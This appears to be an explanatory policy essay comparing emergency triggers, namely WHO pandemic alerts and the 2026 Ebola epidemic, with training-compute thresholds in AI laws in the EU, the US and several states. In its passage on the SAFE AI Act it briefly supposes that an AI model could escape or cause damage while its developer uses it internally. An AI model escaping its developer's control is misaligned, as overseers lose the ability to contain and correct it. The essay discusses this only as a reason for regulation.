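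The harm done by waiting depends on how fast a disease spreads. If infections double every two weeks, weekly infections grow by about 22 percent in the four days between a German district's first day above 100 and the start of restrictions, and 64-fold in twelve weeks. Few outbreaks double unchecked for that long, but the estimated cost of fighting Ebola in 2014 rose about a hundredfold in four months. By the time it was clear that an outbreak was not a false alarm, a sum that might have helped contain it could pay for only a small part of the response.

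The German trigger closed schools after a few days, while the insurance took months to pay out. The harm from a false alarm would have justified the reverse, because closing schools unnecessarily does more damage than an unneeded payout, which would only have cost investors money and raised future premiums. The World Bank could have reduced the conflict between paying quickly and avoiding false alarms by releasing a small sum on weak evidence and keeping the strict conditions for the rest.

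Clare Wenham, one of the London researchers, suggested paying out when the WHO declares an international emergency. That would have released the money 11 weeks sooner for Covid-19, but it would have been much slower for the Congo epidemic, because the WHO did not declare an emergency until July 2019, almost a year after the outbreak began. Madhav and colleagues add that insurers find expert judgments hard to price, and that experts may delay or rush a declaration if they know it will release money.

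The World Bank let the insurance end in July 2020 and closed the whole facility the following April. The newer Pandemic Fund (2025), which the bank hosts, uses a WHO emergency declaration as the main trigger for its board to consider emergency grants, so the declaration does not release money by itself. The WHO declared an emergency over an Ebola outbreak in Central and Eastern Africa on May 17, 2026, allAfrica reported. The fund then offered $220.6 million, according to Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency. That was more than the insurance had paid for Covid-19.

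## The pandemic emergency tier in the International Health Regulations

The WHO emergency declaration that the Pandemic Fund relies on comes from the International Health Regulations. Governments adopted them in 1969 to stop the spread of six diseases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*. They rewrote them after the SARS outbreak of 2003. A country must now notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak that may threaten other countries. The WHO's Director-General can then determine that the outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The Regulations define disease without regard to its source, so a chemical leak or a radiation accident could in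 principle qualify.

Covid-19 showed that the Regulations' only formal alert, the PHEIC, did not distinguish between kinds of emergency. The Director-General determined that Covid-19 was a PHEIC on January 30, 2020, and called it a pandemic 41 days later, on March 11. The word "pandemic" got more attention, but it had no legal meaning under the Regulations, and the Director-General had no stronger alert to issue. A PHEIC was already in force for the Ebola epidemic in Congo, which had barely spread beyond that country. Covid-19 killed almost 15 million people, according to the WHO estimate cited in *Post-Pandemic Reform Discussions in International Health Law* (2024).

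### What counts as a pandemic emergency

The WHO's member governments responded on June 1, 2024, by adopting the World Health Assembly resolution *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024). It amended the Regulations to create a higher alert, the pandemic emergency. The amendments took effect in September 2025, though not for the United States, which rejected them. To qualify as a pandemic emergency, an event must already be a PHEIC and meet every condition in the table.

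| Condition | What it requires | Is a high risk enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A communicable disease | No |
| Spread | Wide geographical spread to and within several countries | Yes |
| Health systems | More illness than health systems in those countries can handle | Yes |
| Disruption | Substantial social or economic disruption, including to travel and trade | Yes |
| Response | A need for rapid, equitable and enhanced international action, involving all of government and society | No |

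None of these conditions sets a numerical threshold. The Regulations do not state how many countries a disease must reach for its spread to be "wide", how full hospitals must be, or how much trade must fall.

Three of the conditions require only a high risk, so the Director-General can act before hospitals fill up. The World Bank's insurance could not pay out on risk alone, since it required deaths in two countries. But judging a risk means making a forecast, and the Regulations do not define "high". A 10 percent chance of another Covid-19 might deserve the alert more than a 60 percent chance of something much milder.

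The conditions on spread and health systems are also linked, because hospitals must be overwhelmed, or at high risk of it, in the several countries to which the disease has spread. An epidemic that devastates one country therefore does not qualify if neighboring countries contain the cases they import, unless wider spread is likely.

The condition on disruption depends partly on how governments behave. If they close their borders in panic after a PHEIC is declared, they cause the kind of disruption that helps to justify the higher alert. The condition on response requires a conclusion about what governments ought to do, which surveillance data cannot provide. The Director-General has to reach that conclusion before declaring the emergency that is supposed to prompt governments to act on it.

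### Who decides, and how the emergency ends

The Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a PHEIC after consulting the affected countries. If they agree that it is, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what to recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the outbreak is a PHEIC. An affected country can therefore delay a determination but cannot veto it.

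The committee only advises. According to the amended articles in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), the Director-General chooses its members from a roster of experts and should include at least one nominated by an affected country. Affected countries can present their case to the committee but cannot postpone its meeting to do so.

The Director-General must consider information from the affected countries, a decision chart annexed to the Regulations, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread and interference with travel and trade. The Regulations assign no weights to these factors. Once the Director-General has determined that an event is a PHEIC, the amended Article 12 also requires the Director-General to decide whether it is a pandemic emergency. The Director-General may decide that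 it is not, but can no longer leave the question open, as happened in the weeks before March 11, 2020.

The rule for ending an emergency is just as open. One ends when the Director-General decides, after consulting the committee and the affected countries, that the event no longer meets the definition. Each alert has its own definition, so the Director-General could presumably end a pandemic emergency and keep the PHEIC in force.

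The recommendations that follow a determination expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, for up to three months at a time. They cannot continue past the second annual Health Assembly after the determination. The longest they can run before someone must review them is therefore about as long as the 13-week minimum for which Extended Benefits must stay on. Their expiry does not end the emergency itself, but it gives the Director-General a regular reason to review it.

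### What a determination activates

After determining that an event is a PHEIC, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations. These can cover screening at airports, quarantine, vaccination, or limits on the movement of people and goods. The Regulations define them as "non-binding advice", so governments may ignore them. A determination also lets the WHO share information about the outbreak that it might otherwise have to keep confidential.

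The 2024 amendments added duties on access to vaccines, medicines, tests and protective equipment. The Congressional Research Service recounts that poorer countries had struggled to get new vaccines and treatments early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Under the amended Article 13, the WHO must work to remove barriers to "timely and equitable access" once there is a PHEIC. It must publish assessments of what countries need and whether they can get and afford it. It must also use or help set up systems for allocating supplies, and help countries expand production if they ask.

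The WHO has few means of carrying out these duties against anyone's will, and nothing in Article 13 allows it to make a company sell its products or a government share its supplies. The WHO must give a country the technical file on a vaccine within 30 days of a request, so that the country's own regulator can review it, but only if the manufacturer has consented. Governments promise to help one another "subject to applicable law and available resources", so a government can still keep scarce doses for its own people. *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), from the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, concludes that the WHO has limited authority to act on access.

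A determination also does not release money under the Regulations. The amendments created a Coordinating Financial Mechanism to help countries find funds for laboratories, surveillance and other preparations. It does not hold money to pay out in an emergency, whereas the World Bank's insurance did.

All these duties begin with a PHEIC. The amended articles apply them to a PHEIC "including a pandemic emergency" and add no further duty when the Director-General chooses the higher alert, which is so far a label for the worst cases. A PHEIC is a weak trigger because somebody has to judge that the conditions are met, but certain duties then follow, mainly for the WHO.

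Declaring a pandemic emergency can still have effects if other laws or agreements attach consequences to it. A government could, for example, pass a law that releases money or medical supplies from a reserve when a pandemic emergency is declared. The Pandemic Agreement is the most important attempt to attach consequences internationally.

### The link to the Pandemic Agreement

Governments adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty, in May 2025. Under its main bargain, countries quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens and receive some of the products that companies develop with them. During a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 percent of their current production of vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease available to the WHO. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. These duties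 would come from contracts between the companies and the WHO, so they would not apply to companies that sign no contract.

This would make the pandemic emergency a real trigger. The Director-General would still have to judge whether an outbreak met the definition, but a decision that it did would start deliveries that companies had agreed to in advance.

None of this is in force. The details are left to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which governments must adopt before the Agreement can open for signature. They originally planned to adopt it in May 2026. In November they recommitted to finishing it in time for the May 2027 Health Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). After that, 60 countries must ratify the Agreement before it takes effect.

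The draft annex also uses the new alert to define which pathogens it covers. The version negotiators discussed in September covered any pathogen that could spread continuously among people and cause a pandemic emergency, Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* for the Third World Network, an advocacy group. Laboratories would have to apply this definition long before any emergency, when they decide whether a newly found virus falls under the sharing rules. Governments were still discussing whether to add a list of pathogens, which would be easier to apply but might leave out the pathogen that causes the next pandemic.

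If the annex succeeds, it will be harder to decide on medical grounds alone whether to declare a pandemic emergency. Countries short of vaccines will have a reason to press for a declaration, and countries that host the manufacturers may have a reason to resist one. Madhav and colleagues raised the same concern about insurance that pays out on an expert's declaration. At present the Director-General can withhold the label with little harm to anyone, so the first test of the new tier is a mild one.

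### The first test: Ebola in 2026

On May 17, 2026, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus determined that an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda was a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) but not a pandemic emergency. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind most Ebola epidemics.

WHO based its determination, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), on small and uncertain numbers. In Congo's Ituri province, laboratories had confirmed eight cases, and health workers suspected another 246 cases and 80 deaths. Uganda had confirmed two cases in its capital, Kampala, within 24 hours of each other. Both patients had come from Congo but had no apparent link to each other, which suggested the virus was circulating more widely than anyone had detected.

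Eight of the first 13 samples had also tested positive, a very high share for a small outbreak. At least four health workers had died with symptoms that suggested a disease like Ebola, and clusters of unexplained deaths had appeared in several districts. Fighting and constant migration made it harder to trace contacts, and no vaccine or treatment for the Bundibugyo virus had been approved. According to the statement, the event was extraordinary, it had already spread across a border, and countries needed to coordinate their surveillance and response.

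The statement did not explain why the epidemic was not a pandemic emergency. Three days later, in remarks published by WHO (2026), Tedros rated the risk as high for the countries and the region but low for the world. The low global rating was probably the main reason, since it is hard to reconcile with a high risk of wide spread to and within several countries.

#### Acting before the committee met

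No Director-General had ever declared a PHEIC before convening an Emergency Committee. Tedros said he had consulted the health ministers of both countries and that the need for action was urgent. Article 12 supports him, since it requires a Director-General who agrees with the affected countries to seek the committee's views on recommendations. But it also lists the committee's advice among the things to consider in making the determination, and on May 17 there was none.

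The committee met on May 19 and agreed with both findings, according to the WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). On May 22, the WHO formally recommended that Congo and Uganda screen departing travelers and follow each patient's contacts for 21 days, and that other countries not suspend flights or refuse entry. Waiting for the committee would have delayed the declaration by only two days, whereas the WHO took almost a year to declare an emergency during the 2018 epidemic in the same region.

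The recommendations were not binding. Anderson (2026) reported in *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat But Not a Global Pandemic Risk* that by May 20 the United States, which has left the WHO, had barred citizens of Congo, Uganda and Sudan from entering. Uganda, by contrast, postponed its annual Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract two million people. Tedros approved another $3.4 million from the WHO's emergency fund. The Pandemic Fund made its much larger offer under its own rules.

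The declaration came quickly once laboratories had identified the virus, but WHO staff thought that the virus had probably already been spreading for a couple of months. Anderson describes several causes of the delay. The early symptoms resemble malaria and typhoid, and the usual Ebola test was designed for another species of the virus and could not detect this one. The only laboratory in Congo able to identify it was in Kinshasa, 1,700 kilometers from the outbreak. No trigger could have prevented this delay, because a formula and a Director-General's decision both depend on cases being detected.

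#### The reviews of August and November

The committee met again on August 18. Tedros agreed with its advice and found that the epidemic was still a PHEIC and still not a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Uganda had found no new cases since July 16. In Congo the epidemic was growing fast and spreading to new areas, which the committee considered of "grave concern", WHO reported.

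New recommendations came out on August 24, just after the first set reached its three-month limit. The same day, the Independent Panel, which reviews the world's readiness for pandemics, warned in *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026) that this could become the deadliest Ebola outbreak in history. The Panel called for much more work with communities, more money and better coordination.

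By November 17, Congo had confirmed 11,613 cases and 5,678 deaths across eight provinces, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). More than 60 percent of the deaths in the previous three weeks had happened outside treatment centers, a sign that many patients were not found in time to be isolated or treated. Kenya and Nigeria had also reported cases, but no new ones since early November, and both had started the 42-day count after which they could declare their outbreaks over.

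On November 18 Tedros kept the PHEIC in force, again on the committee's advice. A week later, WHO updated its recommendations, calling for faster trials of vaccines and treatments and more intensive work in the areas where cases were rising, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). By then the reported total had passed 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, and Tedros had still not used the higher alert.

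Confirmed cases had risen more than a thousandfold since May, partly because laboratories were testing more people, but the epidemic's legal status had not changed. The definition of a pandemic emergency offers a reasonable explanation, because it excludes a catastrophe in one country with limited spread to others unless there is a high risk of wider spread. The epidemic had probably overwhelmed health services in parts of Congo, but Uganda had stopped the spread of the virus, and Kenya and Nigeria appeared to have done so too.

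A pandemic emergency would have given the WHO no additional powers over Ebola, so it is hard to call the lack of one a miss. Even the Pandemic Agreement's share of production would have helped little, because there was no approved vaccine to share. In May, the WHO's research lead expected the most promising candidate to need six to nine months before it was ready for trials. The PHEIC is a better test of what an alert can do, and the results are discouraging. The Director-General declared it with only ten confirmed cases, and the epidemic still grew for six months. The WHO named rising insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response, and an earlier or stronger alert would not have removed it.

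### Numbers or judgment

The main argument against leaving the decision to judgment is that alerts become hard to predict. If experts interpret the same three PHEIC criteria differently from one outbreak to the next, governments cannot tell when an alert will come and may suspect political motives when it does. The pandemic emergency has the same weakness, because the same decision-maker declares it and its conditions are no more exact.

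But declaring an emergency slowly in one outbreak and quickly in another can be consistent, because outbreaks differ. The 2018 Ebola outbreak stayed inside Congo for most of a year, and responders had a vaccine. In the 2026 outbreak, the virus had reached another country's capital before anyone declared an emergency, and no vaccine existed, so a faster declaration was reasonable under the same criteria.

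A numerical threshold would be consistent, but it would have handled the 2026 epidemic badly. If the higher alert had required 1,000 confirmed cases and at least one case in each of three countries, the May count of ten cases in two countries would have fallen far short, although the high share of positive samples already pointed to a much larger outbreak. By November the outbreak would have exceeded the threshold several times over, even though the virus was spreading continuously in only one country. The alert would therefore have missed the period when early help could do most and come after the worst damage was done.

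Early counts are also unreliable. On May 17 the WHO corrected its statement within hours because a patient in Kinshasa it had listed as a confirmed case tested negative on a second test. Kinshasa is a huge city far from Ituri, so that one error might have triggered a formula that counted affected cities or provinces, whereas a person could have waited for the second test. Governments that fear travel bans could also keep their case counts low by testing less, much as German districts could lower their incidence.

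No single numerical threshold would suit every disease, because a thousand cases in a week would be a disaster for Ebola but low for ordinary influenza. The World Bank therefore wrote separate terms for each family of viruses, but a pandemic alert also has to cover diseases that nobody has seen before.

These points favor judgment, but they do not show that the 2024 definition guides it well. David Fidler, an American scholar of global health law, argued soon after the vote that the amendments were not a breakthrough. The text supports him on the new tier, which adds a name and a list of conditions but no powers.

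*IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement”*, a commentary written from an Israeli perspective, credits the new definition of a pandemic emergency with "setting clear criteria for action" and expects it to trigger more effective cooperation. The criteria seem less clear than that, because they depend on words such as "wide", "high" and "substantial". The NUS Centre for International Law's *The New IHR Amendments 2024* (2024) is more cautious, arguing that the amendments as a whole could gradually strengthen countries' capacities, though "only time will tell". It also takes their adoption as proof that governments can still agree on such matters.

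Countries may have agreed to the amendments only because the duties were weak. In June 2024 the US State Department praised the amendments for strengthening global health security while fully respecting national sovereignty. It would have been harder to say that about an alert that automatically closed airports or redirected vaccines. The more an alert burdens the countries it affects, the less willing they are to let a formula or a foreign official trigger it.

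Numerical indicators could still inform the decision without triggering an alert automatically. In its resolution, the Health Assembly asks the Director-General to develop a method of assessing risk for both alerts and to review it regularly with governments. This method could include indicators for each condition, such as the number of countries with sustained transmission or the share of hospitals turning patients away. If an indicator crossed a set level, the Director-General would have to convene the committee, an arrangement similar to the alarm bells that Kamin describes for Congress. The Director-General could still decide against an alert, but would have to explain which condition the outbreak failed to meet, an explanation missing from the statement of May 17. Governments could consider such a change in 2027, when the Health Assembly is due to review how the amended Regulations are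 working.

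## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

No single case count could define a pandemic emergency for every disease, so governments left that alert to the Director-General's judgment. Lawmakers who write rules for AI also cannot describe the danger exactly in advance, but most of them have set a numerical threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models above 10^25 operations. American states have set their threshold at 10^26, ten times higher.

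Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is a proxy for dangerous capabilities. The operations are harmless, but models trained with more of them can usually do more, and some of what they can do is dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems.

### How to estimate training compute

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to predict what comes next, a multiplication and an addition. It performs about four more per parameter to work out how to correct the model. This gives a simple estimate:

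training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The result is in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the European threshold but well under the American one. Meta released models of both sizes in 2024.

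For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only those parameters. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full trillion would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly place the model above both thresholds.

A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, about 4,000 such chips would reach 10^25 operations in 13 weeks. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so an actual run might need two or three times as many.

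Heim and Koessler do not think the choice of method matters much. When they wrote, training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so a 30 percent error amounted to two or three months of growth. An error of that size matters less for the policy as a whole than for a developer whose model is close to the threshold.

The choice of which operations to count matters more. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, a stage called pre-training, and then refine it. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the known relationship between compute and performance rests on pre-training, that later stages add little to the total, and that developers would otherwise have to measure again after every adjustment. Lawmakers mostly chose to count more than pre-training. The EU AI Act's preamble includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, and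 California's law includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for doing a task well.

The lawmakers' decision to count compute used after pre-training has proved better than counting pre-training alone. In 2024, fine-tuning usually used about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and for large models no more than about 14 percent. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning. If it adds 50 percent to a pre-training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold even though pre-training alone is under it.

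### The EU AI Act step by step

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union. A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes it does once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in detail, so they will often know before training ends.

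Along with the notification, the developer may try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model, exceptionally and because of its particular characteristics, does not present systemic risks. A company whose large training run produced a weak model might succeed. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. In that case the Commission must make the case for designation, whereas above the threshold the developer must argue for an exemption. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union counts as having a high impact on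 the market. Six months after designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

Developers of models in this class must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it from theft and attack. They must also meet the requirements for every general-purpose model, such as providing technical documentation and having a copyright policy.

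The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

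The Act also requires the Commission to change the threshold when advances such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. The Commission can raise or lower it without a new statute, but either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block the change.

### The American thresholds

President Biden set the first American threshold in an executive order in October 2023. Companies had to tell the government about models trained, or due to be trained, with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected those models and the results of tests for dangerous behavior. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

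LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that the order defined the models it covered in two complementary ways. One definition described dangerous abilities in words, and the other set numerical thresholds that the Commerce Department could update. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had updated them.

States then adopted the same threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic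 risks.

Before passing the bill, California's legislators raised its revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation. A state agency will advise on updates each year from 2027, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature then amended to resemble California's law, also uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In both states, revenue only determines which developers count as large, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, so a company with no revenue is still covered if its model crosses the compute threshold. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, AEI's *Regulating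 the Frontier* (2026) reports.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Training compute | Company test for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25, or designation | None |
| US executive order | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26; 10^23 for biology | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million |
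| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Before Congress | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending, in two steps |

### What would activate duties under the federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that the three major AI proposals before Congress share a structure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require advanced models to be evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what brings a developer under the rules.

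The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers would have to report on their models and on incidents, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the online forum LessWrong.

A "large" developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. A licensed outside body would also assess whether its precautions are adequate. Each tier keeps the duties of the tiers below it (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*,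 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill without her original co-sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on December 3, would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. The main trigger would be a developer's decision to release one.

Under the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the public or the company's own staff could use them. Testing before internal use matters because a model can escape or do damage while its developer is still using it privately. The Commerce Secretary could also stop a model found to pose a serious and immediate danger, whatever its size.

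*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announces the SAFE proposal, refers to "frontier" models without giving a compute figure. Somebody will still have to decide which models are "frontier" or "advanced", and a regulator might well use compute to do so. The proposal would also allow the government to require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities or the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Training compute is one of those inputs, so the regulator could cap it directly instead of using it only to decide who is covered.

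### The case for compute

Training compute is an appealing trigger in large part because it is known early. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts and knows it before releasing the model. None of the other indicators discussed so far gives such early notice, since benefit claims rise after people lose their jobs and case counts rise after people fall ill. A law with a compute threshold can require a company to tighten its security before it has a dangerous model that could be stolen.

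Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate and gives a single figure whose meaning stays the same, while tests of ability go out of date as models improve. Outsiders can also check it, since a cloud company that rents out chips can see how much compute a customer has used without seeing the customer's model or data.

They also consider compute thresholds hard to evade, since a developer that uses less compute will generally get a less capable model. This argument is persuasive for large cuts in compute but weaker near the threshold. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 operations instead of 10.1 × 10^24 loses almost no capability and avoids the European presumption.

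The other advantage of a compute threshold is that it spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that computing time costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26, using what they call an optimistic rental price and leaving out salaries and experiments. Few university laboratories could pay either sum, but a well-funded start-up could afford the first. The amount of computation a dollar buys was also doubling about every 2.1 years. If that continues, the $7 million run will cost about $3.5 million two years later, and the European threshold will gradually cover smaller companies.

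### How a fixed line goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, it falls to an eighth in two years. If an ability that worries lawmakers takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP today, it would take 5 × 10^24 in two years, half the European threshold. A model with that ability would then no longer be presumed risky, even though it would be just as dangerous.

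The rate is uncertain, with Epoch AI's range for the halving time running from 5 to 14 months. With a 14-month halving time, the same ability would still take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, just above the threshold. With a five-month halving time, it would take 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventh of the threshold. The estimate is also based on how well models from 2012 to 2023 predict text, which is only loosely related to whether they can help someone build a weapon.

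As developers use more compute, ordinary models begin to cross a fixed threshold. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it will be 16 times as great after two years. A model that was at the frontier when it was trained with 10^25 operations will then have used about 6 percent as much compute as the leading models.

Only a few models had crossed 10^25 when European negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30. It projected that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. If that projection holds, the American threshold of 10^26 will cover more models by the end of 2028 than the European threshold of 10^25 did in June 2025.

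A single threshold can miss dangerous models and flag harmless ones in the same year. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned of this in comments to California's working group on AI policy, and called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". It expects that laws that aren't updated will stop covering what they were meant to cover.

Deciding which way the threshold should move is harder. If lawmakers fear a particular ability, such as giving a novice expert help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute to produce. If they fear the unknown abilities of the newest models, it should rise as those models use more compute. Heim and Koessler list other considerations on both sides. A higher threshold makes more sense if experience shows that models of a certain size are safe, or if better defenses make the same model less dangerous.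 A lower one makes more sense if more people become willing to misuse AI.

### Distillation and computation at the time of use

Better algorithms gradually reduce the compute needed to train a model, but distillation can reduce it all at once. In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities with a small fraction of the compute used to train the teacher.

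Suppose a developer uses a teacher model with 405 billion parameters to generate 2 trillion tokens of text, then trains a student model with 8 billion parameters on that text. Training the student takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or about 10^23 FLOP. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting both stages, as the European preamble suggests, still gives a total of about a sixth of the threshold. Training the teacher took far more compute, but that compute does not count toward the student's total.

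Lawmakers can also regulate distilled models directly. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million worth of compute. The distillation in the example above would have used far less, so that rule would not have covered the student model either.

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. A 70-billion-parameter model that produces 100,000 tokens of reasoning performs about 1.4 × 10^16 operations. Doing that for a million problems would still take less than 1 percent of the compute used to train it. A user with a large budget can therefore get better performance from a model than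 its developer saw in testing, without changing its training compute.

The size of this effect varies, but estimates that Heim and Koessler cite suggest that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The first model in this section, trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, might then perform like one trained with 3.2 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The lower figure is above the European threshold and the upper one is also above the American threshold, but the model legally remains below both.

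### Hooker's objection

The AI researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these thresholds in a 2024 essay, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, that small models often outperform much larger ones, and that a fixed number is therefore likely to fail. She also observed that no model then in use met the American threshold. The rule targeted risks that people expected from future models and left the harms of existing ones unexamined.

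Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They say compute is only loosely related to how well a model predicts its training data, which is loosely related to what the model can do, which is loosely related to the risk it poses. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and accept that it may stop working as one if developers find a different way to build AI. They expect that change to be gradual, which would give regulators time to respond.

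Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker expects too much of the threshold. They would use compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. The tests would look for specific dangerous abilities, which are a better guide to risk than compute but take much more work to measure. They would allow a few precautions on the basis of compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

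Regulators in other fields also use thresholds for screening. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and studies the danger in detail only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create.

This answers half of the objection. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer does some paperwork and testing, and the closer look corrects the mistake, but a dangerous model that stays under the threshold never gets that closer look. A first filter can have many false alarms but should have few misses, which is an argument for a low threshold. By that reasoning, 10^25 is a better choice than the American threshold, which is ten times higher. American lawmakers can reply that their threshold applies to fewer companies and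 costs less to enforce, but then the law no longer screens widely.

Hooker suggested that regulators adjust thresholds as the field changes and combine compute with other measures of risk, rather than reject thresholds altogether.

### Ways to keep the line current

A law that lets an agency update the threshold can also require it to do so on a schedule. The July text of the FRONTIER Act calls for a review at least every two years and a delay of at least 180 days before a change takes effect. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it would fall about thirteenfold over those two and a half years.

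A bigger problem in that text is that the regulator must set a threshold that includes the models posing catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account, but may only raise it. If smaller models became dangerous, the regulator would have to ask Congress for a new law. The one-way rule reassures companies that the law will not spread to smaller models, but it prevents the regulator from lowering the threshold, which is the change that algorithmic progress is most likely to require.

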